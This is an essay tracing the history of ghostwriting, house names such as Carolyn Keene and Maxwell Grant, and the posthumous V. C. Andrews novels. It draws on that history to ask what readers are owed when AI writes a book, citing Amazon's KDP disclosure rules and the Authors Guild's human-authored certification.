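# What ghostwriting and house names teach about disclosing AI authorship

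## Who a book says wrote it, and who did

Ghostwriting is writing a text for another person, who publishes it as their own. It is one of several arrangements in which the name on a book's cover is not the writer's own. Some novelists use pen names, and some publishers own a house name, which they assign to one hired writer after another. Readers have bought such books for well over a century, often without knowing it. The subject has come back because language models can now do the hired writer's job, and shops, publishers and writers' organisations have had to decide what to tell buyers.

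In *The Birth of the Authornym*, the legal scholar Laura Heymann (2005) separates the fact of authorship (who wrote the text) from the statement of authorship (the name the public sees). She treats the name as always a choice, even when writers use their own. John Grisham could have published his courtroom dramas as John Smith, and his readers would have judged them no differently. A plainer term for this name is the "credited author", the real or invented person named on the cover as the book's writer.

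The expectation that a book will name its actual writer is fairly recent, and a hidden writer is a secret only when readers have that expectation. Heymann notes that many biblical scholars believe anonymous Church teachers wrote the Gospels and that the saints' names were added later to lend them authority. Readers in the 1700s and early 1800s often did not expect a name, and Jane Austen published as "the author of *Sense and Sensibility*". In early eighteenth-century England, the law typically held the printer or stationer responsible for a publication's contents. Historians mostly place the rise of the author as we know it later in that century, when mass printing and the decline of patronage gave writers a public and something to sell.

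### Pseudonyms, house names, ghosts, co-authors and editors

It helps to ask of any book who worded it, who gets the credit, and who knows.

| Arrangement | Who worded the text | Credited author | Who knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private pseudonym | One writer | A name the writer chose | Usually the publisher; sometimes everybody |
| House name | Several writers, in turn or together | A name that a firm owns | The firm and its writers |
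| Ghostwritten book | A ghostwriter, often from the client's material | The client | Ghostwriter and client, usually the agent and publisher, and readers who study the acknowledgements |
| Acknowledged co-author | Two or more people | All of them | Everybody |
| Edited book | The author, with an editor's changes | The author | Everybody knows that editors exist; few know how much this one changed |

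A private pseudonym is controlled by one writer, even if readers know who that writer is. Mark Twain is an example, since most readers of literature know that he was Samuel Clemens. A house name belongs to a publisher or to a fiction syndicate, a firm that plans series, hires writers to draft them and supplies finished books to publishers. The Nancy Drew books were famously produced this way. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *House Names* gives the example of Maxwell Grant, the byline on the lead stories in *The Shadow*, an American pulp magazine launched in 1931. Walter Gibson wrote most of them, but Lester Dent, Bruce Elliott and Theodore Tinsley wrote others.

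A pseudonym can begin with one writer and later be shared. "Ivar Jorgensen" was originally Paul Fairman's own pen name at the Ziff-Davis magazines, but Howard Browne, Harlan Ellison, Robert Silverberg and others later wrote under it too. Silverberg said he had enjoyed Jorgensen's work before he began writing under the name. Nobody has worked out who wrote under most of the Ziff-Davis bylines, and the records are probably lost. This kind of secrecy also makes it easy to take credit for other people's work. W. Howard Baker was the main user of the house name Peter Saxon, but in the 1970s an occasional contributor, Wilfred McNeilly, claimed to have written most of the Saxon books.

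A ghostwriter is paid to write a text that appears under someone else's name. Unlike "Maxwell Grant", the client is a real person, who may have supplied a memoir's whole story but none of its sentences. The literary scholar Emily Hodgson Anderson (2026), in *What if I told you the ‘AI slop’ debate was over 100 years old?*, writes that publishers do typically name the ghostwriter, but indirectly, perhaps as a friend or consultant in the acknowledgements. Sometimes the name goes on the cover next to the client's, making the ghostwriter more or less an acknowledged co-author.

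Editors also change an author's words, sometimes many of them, without being named on the cover. Heavy editing and ghostwriting differ in degree, and the earliest public fight over a "ghost" was about that difference.

### Where the word came from

In August 1881 the magazine *Vanity Fair* accused Richard Belt, a London sculptor with royal patrons, of passing off other men's carving as his own. Belt sued the fellow sculptor behind the article, Charles Lawes, for libel, and the press called the supposed helper a "ghost". Anderson, in *Ghost Writing*, dates the first use of the word to mean a secret assistant to 1881. Heather Tweed (2016), in *The Case Of The Ghost Sculptor*, describes a courtroom crowded with more than thirty busts and statues, where a string of Royal Academicians testified about technique. Lawes's lawyers had Belt carve a bust in a makeshift studio off the courts so that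 everyone could compare it with an earlier version, but the new bust drew applause. The jury took 35 minutes to find for Belt and awarded him £5,000.

Nobody in the case thought that using assistants was fraudulent in itself. The Spectator's contemporary comment, *The Belt Case*, assumed that every sculptor employed them and supposed that Belt had merely tried to get more out of his than was usual. By Anderson's account, the judge held that an artist could honestly accept some mechanical help, but that the help became "dishonest" past some threshold, which neither he nor anyone since has put a figure on.

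The word moved to books soon afterwards. Word Histories' *notes on 'to ghostwrite' and on 'ghostwriter'* (2025) trace "ghost-written" to Arthur Ransome's *Bohemia in London* of 1907. Ransome recalled a recent outcry against "literary ghosting" as a fraud, and described a trade that continued despite it. Agents sold ghost-written books for twenty to fifty pounds a volume, and paid the hard-up writers who wrote them the weekly wage of a junior clerk. The publishers who bought the books pretended not to know.

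The noun appeared a year later, on 23 July 1908, in a gossip item about New York in the *Lincoln Daily Star* of Lincoln, Nebraska. A young woman in New York had finished a "highly erotic" novel and needed someone to be named as its author. She had written five earlier books, each published under the name of a wealthy society woman, and earned about $5,000 a year from writing. The reporter counted "a dozen or so" such ghost writers in the city, few of whom had ever seen their names in print. Anderson misreports the story in two essays, placing the ghost writers in Lincoln in one and giving the woman's yearly income as the fee for a single book in the other.

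The French had a word for ghostwriters much earlier. In July 1757, the playwright Charles Collé recorded that a man named Monnet was having a comic opera finished by one of his *nègres*. The word literally means "negroes", and Word Histories explains this usage as a reference to servile work.

The Nebraska reporter made fun of the society ladies, who "couldn't edit a laundry list without aid", while the ghost comes across as a sensible woman who preferred cash to fame. The reporter doesn't mention the people who would buy the novel, though they are the ones a false name might mislead. Whether it harms them depends on what they took the name to mean.

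### What a reader may infer from a name

In *Credit Where It's Due*, the law professor Catherine Fisk gives four functions of putting a name to a piece of work: it rewards the maker, exposes the maker to blame, creates a brand, and connects the product with human effort. She is mainly interested in employees who want recognition for their work, but readers can also draw five inferences from a name on a cover.

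1. The book will resemble the last one. *A reader who enjoyed one John Grisham novel looks for the same name to find another.* Heymann compares this to a trademark, which saves a cola drinker from tasting every bottle in the shop. Trademark law does not require that buyers know who makes the cola, only that the mark stands for a single source, so an invented name can do this job perfectly well.

2. Someone answers for it. *A reader who finds an invented quotation in a newspaper can tell from the byline which reporter to blame.* This is an old use of names. Fisk notes that early copyright rules identified authors so that the authorities could prosecute them for heresy, sedition or libel. When a person or organisation accepts legal or professional answerability for what it publishes, the usual term is editorial responsibility. Medical editors rely on the same idea in the ICMJE's *Use of AI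 by Authors*, a rule from their international committee: chatbots cannot be authors, because they cannot be responsible for the work.

3. The author lived the events or knows the subject. *A reader of a prison memoir assumes that the person on the cover was in the prison.* Julia Watson (2018), in *The Exquisite Ironies of Philippe Lejeune*, quotes the French theorist Lejeune, for whom autobiography is "a contract of identity that is sealed by the proper name". Lejeune's contract is about who had the life. It is less clear that it covers who typed it up.

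4. The author's skill earned the credit. *A reader who admires the dialogue in a novel thinks better of the novelist for it.* Belt had to carve a bust in a law court to defend this one.

5. A human being wrote it. *A reader moved by a poem about grief supposes that somebody, whatever their name, knew what grief was.*

One of these inferences can be wrong while another is right. Books under a house name can offer the same sort of adventure every month, even though the name doesn't identify the writer whose skill readers admire. A ghostwritten memoir can be accurate about the client's life but quite misleading about how the client writes. Fisk thinks some of these fictions are semi-voluntary, since listeners half know that a politician did not write the speech but still treat it as evidence of what the speaker thinks and feels.

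The older arrangements all left the fifth inference true. The society lady's novel, the Shadow stories and the comic opera of 1757 were all written by people, however badly paid. Nobody needed to say so, and publishing never developed a way to. That has changed. *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (Publishers Weekly, 2025) reports that when the Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a certificate for human-written books, it warned that readers may not know whether a person or an AI wrote the book in front of them.

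One could object that the fifth inference adds nothing to the others. Suppose a retired surgeon supplies all the stories, checks every line and accepts the blame for mistakes, while a model words the text. Readers of the same surgeon's ghostwritten memoir would have known no more about whose prose they were reading. Do readers of the model's version lack anything they had a right to expect? The Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question*, written after a publisher cancelled a novel over allegations of AI use, argues that they do, because readers want a human connection with the author and feel cheated when they find there was none. The Guild is hardly neutral, since its members compete with machine-made books, but its claim about how readers feel can be tested.

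### What counts as AI writing, and who has to hear about it

The most widely used definitions of AI-generated and AI-assisted material come from Amazon. Since 6 September 2023, according to The Bookseller's *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content*, anyone who self-publishes through Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP) has had to report the first but not the second. Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* distinguish the two by who created the actual content. Text is AI-generated if a model produced the wording, even if a person edited it heavily. It is AI-assisted if a person wrote the wording and used a model for ideas, research, checking or correction. AI-generated text under a person's name therefore resembles a ghostwritten book with a model as the ghostwriter, while AI-assisted text resembles an edited book.

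Amazon's line between AI-generated and AI-assisted text is usable but lopsided, because it depends on who wrote the first draft. A novelist who rewrites nearly every sentence of a model's draft has still published AI-generated text, while one who has a model "refine" nearly every sentence of her own draft has published AI-assisted text, though fewer of the final words may be hers. Authors also contribute more than wording. The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Authors* recommends that writers tell readers if they followed a detailed AI outline of plot, setting and characters, even though the author could have written every sentence of such a book.

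Disclosure to readers is a statement they can see about who or what wrote a text. Disclosure within the trade goes only to a client, agent, publisher, shop or registry. Amazon's rule requires only the second kind. The Guild notes in its guidance that Amazon does not make the answers public, and asks it to start. Mediabistro's *Ghostwriters Just Got an AI Rulebook. Here’s What’s in It* (2026) describes guidelines from April 2026 under which ghostwriters should tell clients about three tiers of AI use: clerical jobs such as transcription; research and brainstorming; and drafting text. Clients must say if the notes they hand over came from a chatbot. These duties are only between writer and client, so a book could satisfy all of them without giving its buyers any hint that AI was used.

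Disclosure to readers takes two main forms. An AI label is a notice that AI made a text wholly or partly, and a human-authored mark, like the Guild's, is a logo or certificate stating that a person wrote it. Both depend on somebody telling the truth, or on an AI detector, which is software that estimates whether a model wrote a text. Readers may also object when AI use is disclosed. In February 2023 Vanderbilt University sent its students a message about a fatal shooting at another university, with a line in tiny type saying the text was paraphrased from ChatGPT. Anderson recounts that students objected at once and the university apologised. Researchers can measure a milder form of this reaction, called the disclosure penalty, which is how far a reader's rating of a text or its author drops when the reader learns that AI was used. The occasion surely made the reaction at Vanderbilt worse,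 and a condolence message is very different from a thriller.

For more than a century, readers have bought books written by someone other than the credited author, and they have forgiven some of these arrangements much more readily than others. Which lessons of that history apply to text written by a machine, and which held only because a person always wrote the book?

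## Fiction syndicates and house names

Edward Stratemeyer, a New Jersey writer of dime novels and boys' stories, founded the best-known fiction syndicate in 1905. He had written enough books to see that owning a series would pay better than writing one. The New York Public Library's *Stratemeyer Syndicate records* (2013), a guide to the firm's papers, quotes his plan to have publishers issue books under "several trade-mark pen names which are my business property". About twenty hired writers worked for him, and Fortune's *For It Was Indeed He* (1934) credits him with writing or conceiving more than 800 cheap children's books by his death in 1930. The invented authors credited on these books included Victor Appleton, Laura Lee Hope, Franklin W. Dixon and Carolyn Keene. People who now sell AI-drafted books under many pen names follow much the same plan, but without hired writers.

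### From index cards to Carolyn Keene

The first Nancy Drew mystery, *The Secret of the Old Clock*, came out in 1930. Geoffrey Lapin's *The Ghost of Nancy Drew* (1989) traces its history from the start.

The Hardy Boys, a mystery series credited to Franklin W. Dixon and drafted by the Canadian journalist Leslie McFarlane, had sold well to boys, and Stratemeyer wanted an equivalent for girls. He offered the job to Mildred Augustine Wirt, a young Iowa journalist better known by her later married name, Benson. She had answered his advertisement for writers a few years earlier and had since written several volumes of his flagging Ruth Fielding series.

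Stratemeyer sent Benson the plot on index cards. They listed the characters' names and relationships and summarized the story, about a missing will, in a paragraph or two. Fortune describes an outline of three typed pages, which writers had between a week and a month to turn into a book. Both accounts may be right, since Lapin says the Nancy Drew outlines grew over the years from a paragraph to several pages. This is hard to check because the New York Public Library has neither outlines nor original manuscripts for the early volumes. Benson recalled that she could not avoid some of the hackneyed names and situations, so she concentrated on making Nancy different from other heroines of the day.

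Stratemeyer paid her $125 for the finished manuscript, and she signed a release. Lapin describes the earlier release that came with each $100 payment for Ruth Fielding, in which she gave up all claims to authorship, the plots, the characters, and the names of the heroine and the invented author. (A modern American publisher might get a similar result from the work-made-for-hire rule, which treats the hiring party as the author from the start.) Syndicate writers received no royalties and agreed never to reveal their identities or pen names.

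The fee was small compared with what a successful book earned. Fortune puts the royalty on a fifty-cent book at three to five cents a copy, so a $125 manuscript paid for itself after roughly 2,500 to 4,200 sales, ignoring office costs. The usual printing was 10,000 to 20,000 copies. Stratemeyer treated his writers decently by the standards of the trade. He paid promptly and made loans to writers in trouble. American Heritage recounts that he also left his ghosts lump sums equal to a tenth of everything the Syndicate had ever paid them, which came to $12.50 for a single Nancy Drew book.

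Editing came next. Stratemeyer told Benson that her heroine was "much too flip" and that readers would never take to her, but he sent the manuscript to Grosset & Dunlap anyway. The publishers disagreed and asked for two more by the same writer. The Syndicate normally did much of the publisher's work itself. According to *Stratemeyer Syndicate*, an online history of the firm, Stratemeyer hired illustrators and proofreaders, wrote the dust jackets, and paid for the metal printing plates, which he leased to publishers. By Fortune's estimate, the whole process took about forty days.

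Grosset & Dunlap issued the first three Nancy Drew books together in 1930, under the name Carolyn Keene. Stratemeyer died that May. His daughters, Harriet Adams and Edna Stratemeyer, took over the firm and kept using the name. When the Depression led Adams to cut the fee to $75, Benson turned down the next three books. Adams gave them to Walter Karig, a novelist and war historian who already wrote for her, and they appeared on schedule. Benson came back in 1934 for better pay. A writer who sold under her own name could have taken her readers with her, or at least threatened to.

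### How many of them Benson wrote

Benson wrote 23 of the first 30 Nancy Drew books, as University of Maryland Libraries' *The Mystery of Carolyn Keene* states. Lapin's title list credits her with volumes 1 to 7, 11 to 25 and 30. *The Case of the Missing Author*, an article by Polutta, a Library of Congress cataloguer, gives her 23 of the first 25, but Karig wrote three of those, volumes 8 to 10, so Benson cannot have written more than 22.

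Lapin's list has good provenance. Benson first sent a list of her books to the University of Iowa's library in 1953, when she had little to gain from doing so. According to the University of Iowa Libraries, librarian Frank Paluka expanded it, and lawyers later used it in court, where Benson also identified the releases she had signed.

This is a count of manuscripts, and from the late 1940s the Syndicate altered her text more and more before printing it. Lapin says it rewrote all of volume 24, *The Clue in the Old Album*. From 1959 it also replaced the early books with shorter versions under the same titles. Readers could learn from a line on the copyright page that the text was new, but not who had written either version.

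Benson was also several other invented women. The attributions below combine Lapin's and Maryland's.

| House name | Series | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Carolyn Keene | Nancy Drew, volumes 1–30 | Benson 23; Karig 3; Iris Vinton and others 4 |
| Carolyn Keene | The Dana Girls | McFarlane 1–4; Benson 5–16; then Adams and others |
| Alice B. Emerson | Ruth Fielding | Other writers 1–22; Benson 23–30 |
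| Frances K. Judd | Kay Tracey | Anna Perrott Wright 1–2; Benson 3–14 |
| Helen Louise Thorndyke | Honey Bunch | Josephine Lawrence 1–16; Benson 18–22 |

### Keeping the secret

Stratemeyer had practical reasons for secrecy. According to Fortune, he wanted to be able to replace a writer without losing a valuable name, and it would have hurt business if the public knew he could. He never let his writers' appointments overlap, so that they would not meet in his office. When one of them, St. George Rathborne, talked too freely in the trade about his books, Stratemeyer warned him to stop.

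Readers wrote to the invented authors, and when some insisted on knowing about the life of May Hollis Barton, a publisher's assistant made one up. Stratemeyer's daughters refused to authorise any biography of him because it would have revealed the secret. They asked Fortune's reporter what their customers would think on learning that their father had invented all the authors.

The firm was tougher with people who might put the facts in print. Benson told the Iowa librarians that the firm had objected when the Library of Congress tried to list her books, and had threatened another writer with a lawsuit. When Nancy Drew reached television, the Syndicate's lawyers wrote to remind Benson that they would take legal action if she claimed the character. She was careful, and in 1964 she described her contract to Paluka on the understanding that he would not publish what she told him.

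This worked well on readers such as Lapin, who had read the books as a child and always assumed there was a Ms Keene. In 1963, as a student volunteer in the Atlantic City library, he noticed that the catalogue cards read "Carolyn Keene, pseudonym", with no real name after it. He asked the staff, but nobody knew the real name or seemed to care.

In the 1960s Harriet Adams began to tell the press that she was Carolyn Keene. A 1969 article in *Saturday Review* presented her as the "grandmotherly lady" who had written the series since it began. Benson wrote to Paluka that by 1977 Adams no longer admitted that anyone had ghostwritten any of the Nancy Drews, though she allowed that the firm had sometimes used "half ghosts" for other series. Adams had a serious claim to part of the work, since she had run the firm for decades, edited and revised the books, and written later volumes. But she had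 not written the early ones, though the New York Public Library's guide still says that she chose to "reveal her identity" as Keene.

This matters for any rule that relies on voluntary disclosure of authorship. The Syndicate eventually told the public who had written Nancy Drew, but its answer was wrong, and it was more misleading than the pseudonym because it was much easier to believe. Adams had the releases in her files and a financial interest in the answer, and the woman who could contradict her had signed away the right to do so.

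### How it came out, several times

Reports of the secret appeared for sixty years before most readers noticed. Fortune described the whole operation in April 1934, including the fees, outlines and invented authors. It named Howard Garis as the man who filled in the outlines for every Tom Swift book, but wrongly listed Nancy Drew among Stratemeyer's own works.

By 1940 a biographical directory, *American Women 1939–1940*, had listed Carolyn Keene as one of Benson's pseudonyms. Lapin found the entry through a pencilled note in a Baltimore library's book index. In the mid-1950s Time's *Chip Off the Old Block* told a much larger readership that Victor Appleton had never existed. In 1976 Leslie McFarlane published a memoir of his years as the Hardy Boys' ghostwriter, in which he also acknowledged writing Dana Girls books.

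The 1980 trial arose from a quarrel over royalties. The Syndicate had moved its new titles to Simon & Schuster, and Grosset & Dunlap, its longtime publisher, sued both the Syndicate and Simon & Schuster's parent company, Gulf & Western. Grosset, which had sold the books under the invented names for half a century, argued in part that the Syndicate could not take them elsewhere because ghostwriters had written them and the Syndicate had never truly owned them.

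It found one by accident when an editor telephoned Benson about reissuing Penny Parker, a series she had written under her own name. Benson asked how the trial was going, and when the editor asked why she was interested, she replied, "I wrote the books." On the opening day in the Manhattan courtroom, Adams greeted her with "I thought that you were dead." Benson testified for two days. By Lapin's account, Adams acknowledged Benson's authorship when lawyers showed her the releases, but still insisted that she had written the books herself. She became so flustered under cross-examination that she fell out of the witness chair.

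Accounts of the result conflict. Lapin says the judge found for the Syndicate and all its titles went to Simon & Schuster, but the New York Public Library says Grosset won the copyright in the titles it then had in print. *31 Days of Nancy Drew Topic #30* (2019), from the fan group Nancy Drew Sleuths, whose writer was researching a biography of Benson, gives the most plausible version. It says Simon & Schuster won the right to publish new stories, while Grosset kept the right to reprint the first 56 hardbacks. This fits the fact that two publishers went on selling Nancy Drew.

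Even sworn testimony did not change what most people believed. When Adams died in 1982, her obituaries credited her with all the Nancy Drew, Hardy Boys, Bobbsey Twins and Tom Swift books. Later that year Lapin persuaded the Library of Congress to credit Benson with everything she had written. The wider public learned of Benson only after April 1993, when the University of Iowa held a Nancy Drew conference for about 500 fans, collectors and scholars, and ABC News made her its Person of the Week. The conference came about because a journalism-school secretary had found Benson's file two years earlier while clearing out old alumni records.

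So disclosure in a trial record, a business magazine or a reference book reached hardly any of the books' buyers. The same would presumably be true of an AI declaration stored in a shop's database.

### What the critics minded

The best known of the Syndicate's many enemies in its heyday was Franklin K. Mathiews, chief librarian of the Boy Scouts of America, who published "Blowing Out the Boy's Brains" in *The Outlook* in November 1914. He argued that cheap adventure stories debauched a boy's imagination by over-stimulating it, much as strong drink debauches the body. *Children's Book Week (2016)* recounts that he also objected that publishers were passing off old dime novels in hard covers, which was true of some series but not most. He found the plots ridiculous too, citing a boy of about sixteen who commanded a Navy submarine.

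The campaign had some effect. Women in Portland, Oregon, stood by bookshop counters to talk customers out of buying, and some booksellers returned their Tom Swift books. Librarians banned the books. Fortune reports that Stratemeyer was unconcerned by the bans, since a child who could not borrow a book would have to buy it. He was more sensitive to public criticism, and threatened to sue officials of the Brooklyn Public Library after one of their staff condemned his books.

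Mathiews's remedies show that he wanted better stories at the same price. He persuaded Grosset & Dunlap to reprint approved boys' books at fifty cents, and he talked the writer Percy Keese Fitzhugh into producing a more respectable scout series. He did not ask publishers to disclose who had written the books he objected to.

Children liked the books very much. Carleton Washburne, the school superintendent of Winnetka, Illinois, and the research assistant Mabel Vogel collected the opinions of more than 36,000 pupils in 34 cities and towns. They turned the results into a guide for the American Library Association, *Winnetka graded book list* (Washburne and Vogel, 1926). According to *Fortune*, 98 per cent of the pupils named fifty-cent books, and most of those pupils said they liked Tom Swift best.

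Washburne and Vogel ranked books by multiplying the number of children who had enjoyed a book by the number of cities where children had read it, as Vogel (1925) explains in *Children Assist in Choosing Best Books*. This stopped a single keen teacher from pushing a book up the list. *Stories of William Tell* was liked by 100 children but read in only four cities, so it scored 400. *Stories of American Life and Adventure* scored 430 with only 43 admirers, because it was read in ten cities.

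The team also watched children choose books in libraries. Of the 215 books the children took down to look at, they kept 103, mostly for the subject and often for the appearance. They put back the other 112, 63 per cent of them on looks alone. Authors barely feature in Vogel's account. One girl of fourteen did say she liked "Seaman's books" because they were "full of mystery and not too deep", but a house name could have served her just as well.

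Mathiews came closest to objecting to the hidden authorship itself. His 1914 article described a man of ideas whose hired writers worked up stories from his outlines. The passage probably wasn't an attack on Stratemeyer, though people have often read it as one, because Mathiews seemed to think Stratemeyer was simply an author when he wrote to him the following March. Mathiews was asking about *Safe and Sane Books for Boys and Girls*, a booklet by one John Tupper Brownell. Brownell warned parents against trashy juvenile fiction by former dime novelists and recommended the Syndicate's books as better ones. Mathiews eventually worked out that Brownell was Stratemeyer, and made fun in print of the "fiction factory" and its literary genius.

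Brownell seems to me the worse deception of the two, because advice about what to buy is worth little when it secretly comes from the seller.

 A parent who bought a book on Brownell's word had a better reason to feel cheated than a child who believed in Carolyn Keene.

The other recorded complaints were about credit. Benson told Paluka in 1973 that she hated "to see facts distorted", and a colleague of his at Iowa called Adams's statements "blatant lies". Both objected to a real woman claiming another's work, and neither minded the invented name. This is weak evidence that readers consented, since most were children and few of them knew there was anything to object to.

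### Names that outlive their writers

Pulp publishers kept their house names in use even longer. Nick Carter, a fictional detective whose name was often also the byline on his stories, first appeared in 1886, and publishers were still releasing new Nick Carter novels a century later. Frederick Dey, one of many writers behind the name, wrote a great many of the early ones and liked to boast that he was the one and only Nick Carter. The same firm, Street & Smith of New York, owned Maxwell Grant, the byline on the Shadow stories, and Kenneth Robeson, the credited author of the Doc Savage novels, most of which Lester Dent wrote. Syracuse University Libraries' *Street & Smith Records* include radio scripts for all three heroes.

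Stratemeyer knew the value of an author's name, especially his own. In January 1912 Street & Smith reprinted one of his stories in a five-cent weekly under his real name. He protested that an author had nothing to trade on but his name, and asked the publisher to print a notice telling readers the story had appeared there by mistake.

House names of this kind were invented from the start, or nearly so, but V. C. Andrews was a real novelist whose name became a house name after she died. She made her reputation in 1978 with *Flowers in the Attic*, a paperback about children whose family mistreats them, and wrote six more similar novels. Her advance for the first book was $7,500, and by 1986 her publisher, Pocket Books, was offering $3 million for the next two. She died on 19 December that year. What happened next is unusually well documented because her estate ended up in a tax dispute, and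 District Judge Payne (1994) set out the whole history in *Estate of Andrews v. United States*.

On the day Andrews died, the head of Pocket Books' parent division said the books could continue if somebody could imitate her style. Her editor tried and failed. Her agent then suggested another client, a little-known horror writer named Andrew Neiderman (the judge spells it Niederman). He read all of Andrews's novels, typed them into a computer, and analysed her style, plots and characters. By March 1987 he had written a sample chapter that satisfied the publisher. His contract stated that Andrews "shall be considered the author", and later contracts forbade him to reveal his part in the books.

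The first of them, *Garden of Shadows*, came out in October 1987 and was a success within a week. Newspapers had reported Andrews's death, but the books did not mention it until 1990, in *Dawn*, the fifth that Neiderman wrote. The notice said that Andrews had worked harder as she grew ill, hoping to finish as many stories as possible, and that her family had promised to "make them available to her readers". The judge found that this would lead readers to think she had largely completed the stories. In fact, the family had found about a hundred pages of manuscript in her house, and Neiderman used none of it in the books.

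This notice was a disclosure to readers, but on the question of who wrote the book, it only misled them. The judge declined to discuss the ethics of the notice but noted that its main purpose was promotional.

Publicity about the ghostwriting soon followed. In March 1991 one of the executors wrote to Neiderman that the latest royalty payment was down by about 35 per cent, and suggested that people had bought the earlier books because they thought Andrews had written them. Figures for what disclosure may cost are rare, but this one is weak evidence because it covers a single payment, which could have fallen for other reasons, such as the timing of new releases. The executor was also negotiating Neiderman's next contract, and so had a strong incentive to tell him that the name mattered more than the writing.

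### The price of a name

When Andrews died, her executors did not list her name among her assets. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decided that her name was an asset, valued it at $1,244,910.84, and demanded more tax. The executors paid and sued for a refund. Judge Payne had no precedent for valuing a dead author's name, so he had to ask what a well-informed buyer would have paid for it on the day she died.

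Both sides started from an advance of about $1.5 million for one book but reached very different valuations. The IRS assumed eight ghostwritten novels, or $12 million in advances. It then subtracted the agent's commission, discounted the later income to its 1986 value, and made deductions for the text, the marketing and the risk that the ghostwriter would fail. The estate's expert counted only one book. He subtracted $500,000 in expenses, cut the remaining $1 million by 85 per cent for risk, and arrived at $140,000 after a hypothetical negotiation.

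The judge agreed with the estate that nobody in December 1986 could have counted on eight books, since the publisher would have dropped the project if the first had flopped. But he thought a risk discount of 85 per cent was far too high for an author with such loyal readers, and used the IRS's figure of 33 per cent. He started from the full advance for the first book, $1.55 million:

($1,550,000 − $500,000) × (1 − 0.33) = $703,500

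Barooshian writes in *A Thriller in Tax Court* (2017) that the ruling changed the thinking of estate planners, who had commonly assumed that the right to exploit a dead person's name had no value for estate tax.

The sum probably overstates what the name was worth by itself. The judge acknowledged that the publishing contract covered a bundle of rights, but he subtracted only the costs and the risk, not the value of continuing Andrews's existing characters and families. The IRS's own legal expert, Peter Jaszi, had proposed dividing the bundle equally among her copyrights, her name and likeness, and the new text. Still, the name clearly had some value without the characters, since in 1989 the publisher ordered three more novels in Andrews's style that would not use them.

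The judge's best evidence was how *Garden of Shadows* had sold. Paperbacks like hers rarely got reviews, so the first buyers relied mostly on the advertising, which presented it as a new book by Andrews. He concluded that they were paying partly for her name. They believed she had written it, and the publisher hid Neiderman's role mainly because that belief sold books.

### Names that admit to being shared

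Writers can share a name openly. Erin Hunter, the credited author of the *Warriors* novels about clans of wild cats, has been a team since the series began in 2003. The editor Victoria Holmes planned the stories, and Kate Cary and Cherith Baldry wrote the early volumes, which is close to how Stratemeyer worked. But the writers have talked openly about the arrangement, and whoever wrote a given volume receives "special thanks" in its opening pages. Children can still find more of the stories by looking under Hunter.

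Carolyn Keene has become a name of this sort too. On its page for one of the old Nancy Drew hardbacks, Penguin Random House (2015) tells buyers that Keene is a pen name used by a variety of authors, and that Benson was the first and wrote 23 of the original 30 books. It also names four others. In three sentences, the publisher discloses about as much as the Syndicate spent fifty years trying to hide.

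Such a notice is perhaps the closest thing in older publishing to an AI label. Buyers can still use the name to judge what sort of book it is, without inferring that one person wrote them all. This is easier to admit than AI use, though, because everyone the notice names is a person and most of the books are old favourites.

Not every seller names the ghostwriter. Passage Press lists Carolyn Keene as the author of its *Nancy Drew Mystery Stories*, a $69.95 boxed set due out on 27 October 2026. The set restores the original 1930s text of the first three books, which Benson wrote for $125 each.

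## Ghostwriting for a named person

A ghostwriter's client, unlike a house name such as Carolyn Keene, is a real person who can give interviews and accept prizes, and who has to face questions when something in the book turns out to be false.

Nobody knows how many books have a ghostwriter. Anderson found several ghostwriting websites that say more than half of the current *New York Times* non-fiction bestsellers are ghostwritten, and many agents and ghostwriters told her the true figure was higher. All of these sources make money from ghostwriting, so they have an interest in making it look normal.

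### How the book gets made

The typical client is a celebrity or professional who has a story or some expertise but lacks the time or skill to write a book. An agent or publisher often finds the writer. The writer and client then talk, usually for months. The writer drafts, the client asks for changes, and the book goes to press only after the client approves it.

The ghostwriting of Prince Harry's memoir *Spare* (2023) is unusually well documented, because the ghostwriter, J. R. Moehringer, described the work in a magazine essay a few months after publication. Moehringer is a Pulitzer-winning journalist who had ghostwritten memoirs for the tennis player Andre Agassi and the Nike founder Phil Knight. According to Michael Schaub of Kirkus Reviews, Moehringer hesitated to take the job because Harry wasn't sure how much he wanted to say, and two earlier clients with similar doubts had cancelled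 their memoirs. The lack of a deadline persuaded him. The Evening Times reports that the two then spent two years working through long Zoom calls, text messages and visits to Harry's home.

Moehringer and Harry wanted somewhat different books. Moehringer cared about scenes and storytelling, while Harry hoped to rebut every lie published about him. Guy's *Prince Harry’s ‘Spare’ ghostwriter reveals the process behind record-breaking memoir* describes their row over a military exercise in which fellow soldiers brought up Harry's dead mother. Harry wanted to include his clever reply because people had always questioned his intelligence. Moehringer argued against it until he was shouting at Harry over Zoom, and feared he had gone too far. So a ghostwriter can do much more than take dictation, though he may have to worry about overstepping.

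Somebody leaked Moehringer's name before publication. Journalists began to harass his family, and one appeared at the window of his study. He had spent two years helping Harry describe, in the first person, what such attention was like. Now he felt he had understood nothing and wanted to try those pages again. "Empathy is thin gruel compared with the marrow of experience," he wrote. Readers would have taken the pages as Harry's testimony about events in his own life, but Moehringer wrote at least some of the sentences about how those events felt, before he had experienced anything like them.

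Contracts give the ghostwriter a flat fee, a share of the royalties, or both. Anderson says high-end ghostwriters charge fees in the mid-six figures, and that Moehringer supposedly received an advance of $1 million. Publishers Weekly gives the rumoured price of *Spare* as $20 million, so if both rumours are right, his advance was a twentieth of the book's price.

Most contracts also require confidentiality, but the ghostwriter's existence need not be secret. The press had named Moehringer as the ghostwriter of *Spare* well before the book came out. Clients seem to worry more about what he did afterwards. In The Millions' *Prince Harry’s Ghostwriter Broke the Rules*, a working ghostwriter complains that Moehringer ignored the trade's cardinal rule, never to make the client look bad. The writer reports that clients now ask, "You're not going to do that to me, are you?"

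The last important clause is the warranty of originality. Anderson describes it as the ghostwriter's promise to the client to have checked the text for errors and plagiarism, using software such as iThenticate. That program compares a manuscript with existing text, so it can find a copied paragraph but cannot check whether the client really met the people in the anecdotes. The client normally gives the publisher a similar promise, often relying on the ghostwriter's, and readers never see either one.

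### Forms of credit

What readers do see is the credit, if there is one.

| Form of credit | Example | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| None | V. C. Andrews's posthumous novels, at first | That the person on the cover wrote the book, which is false |
| Thanks in the preface or acknowledgements | Senator John F. Kennedy's thanks to his aide Theodore Sorensen in *Profiles in Courage* | Somebody helped, in a way the reader has to guess |
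| "With" | The broadcaster Mike Wallace's *Between You and Me*, written with Gary Paul Gates | A second person did some of the writing, and quite possibly most of it |
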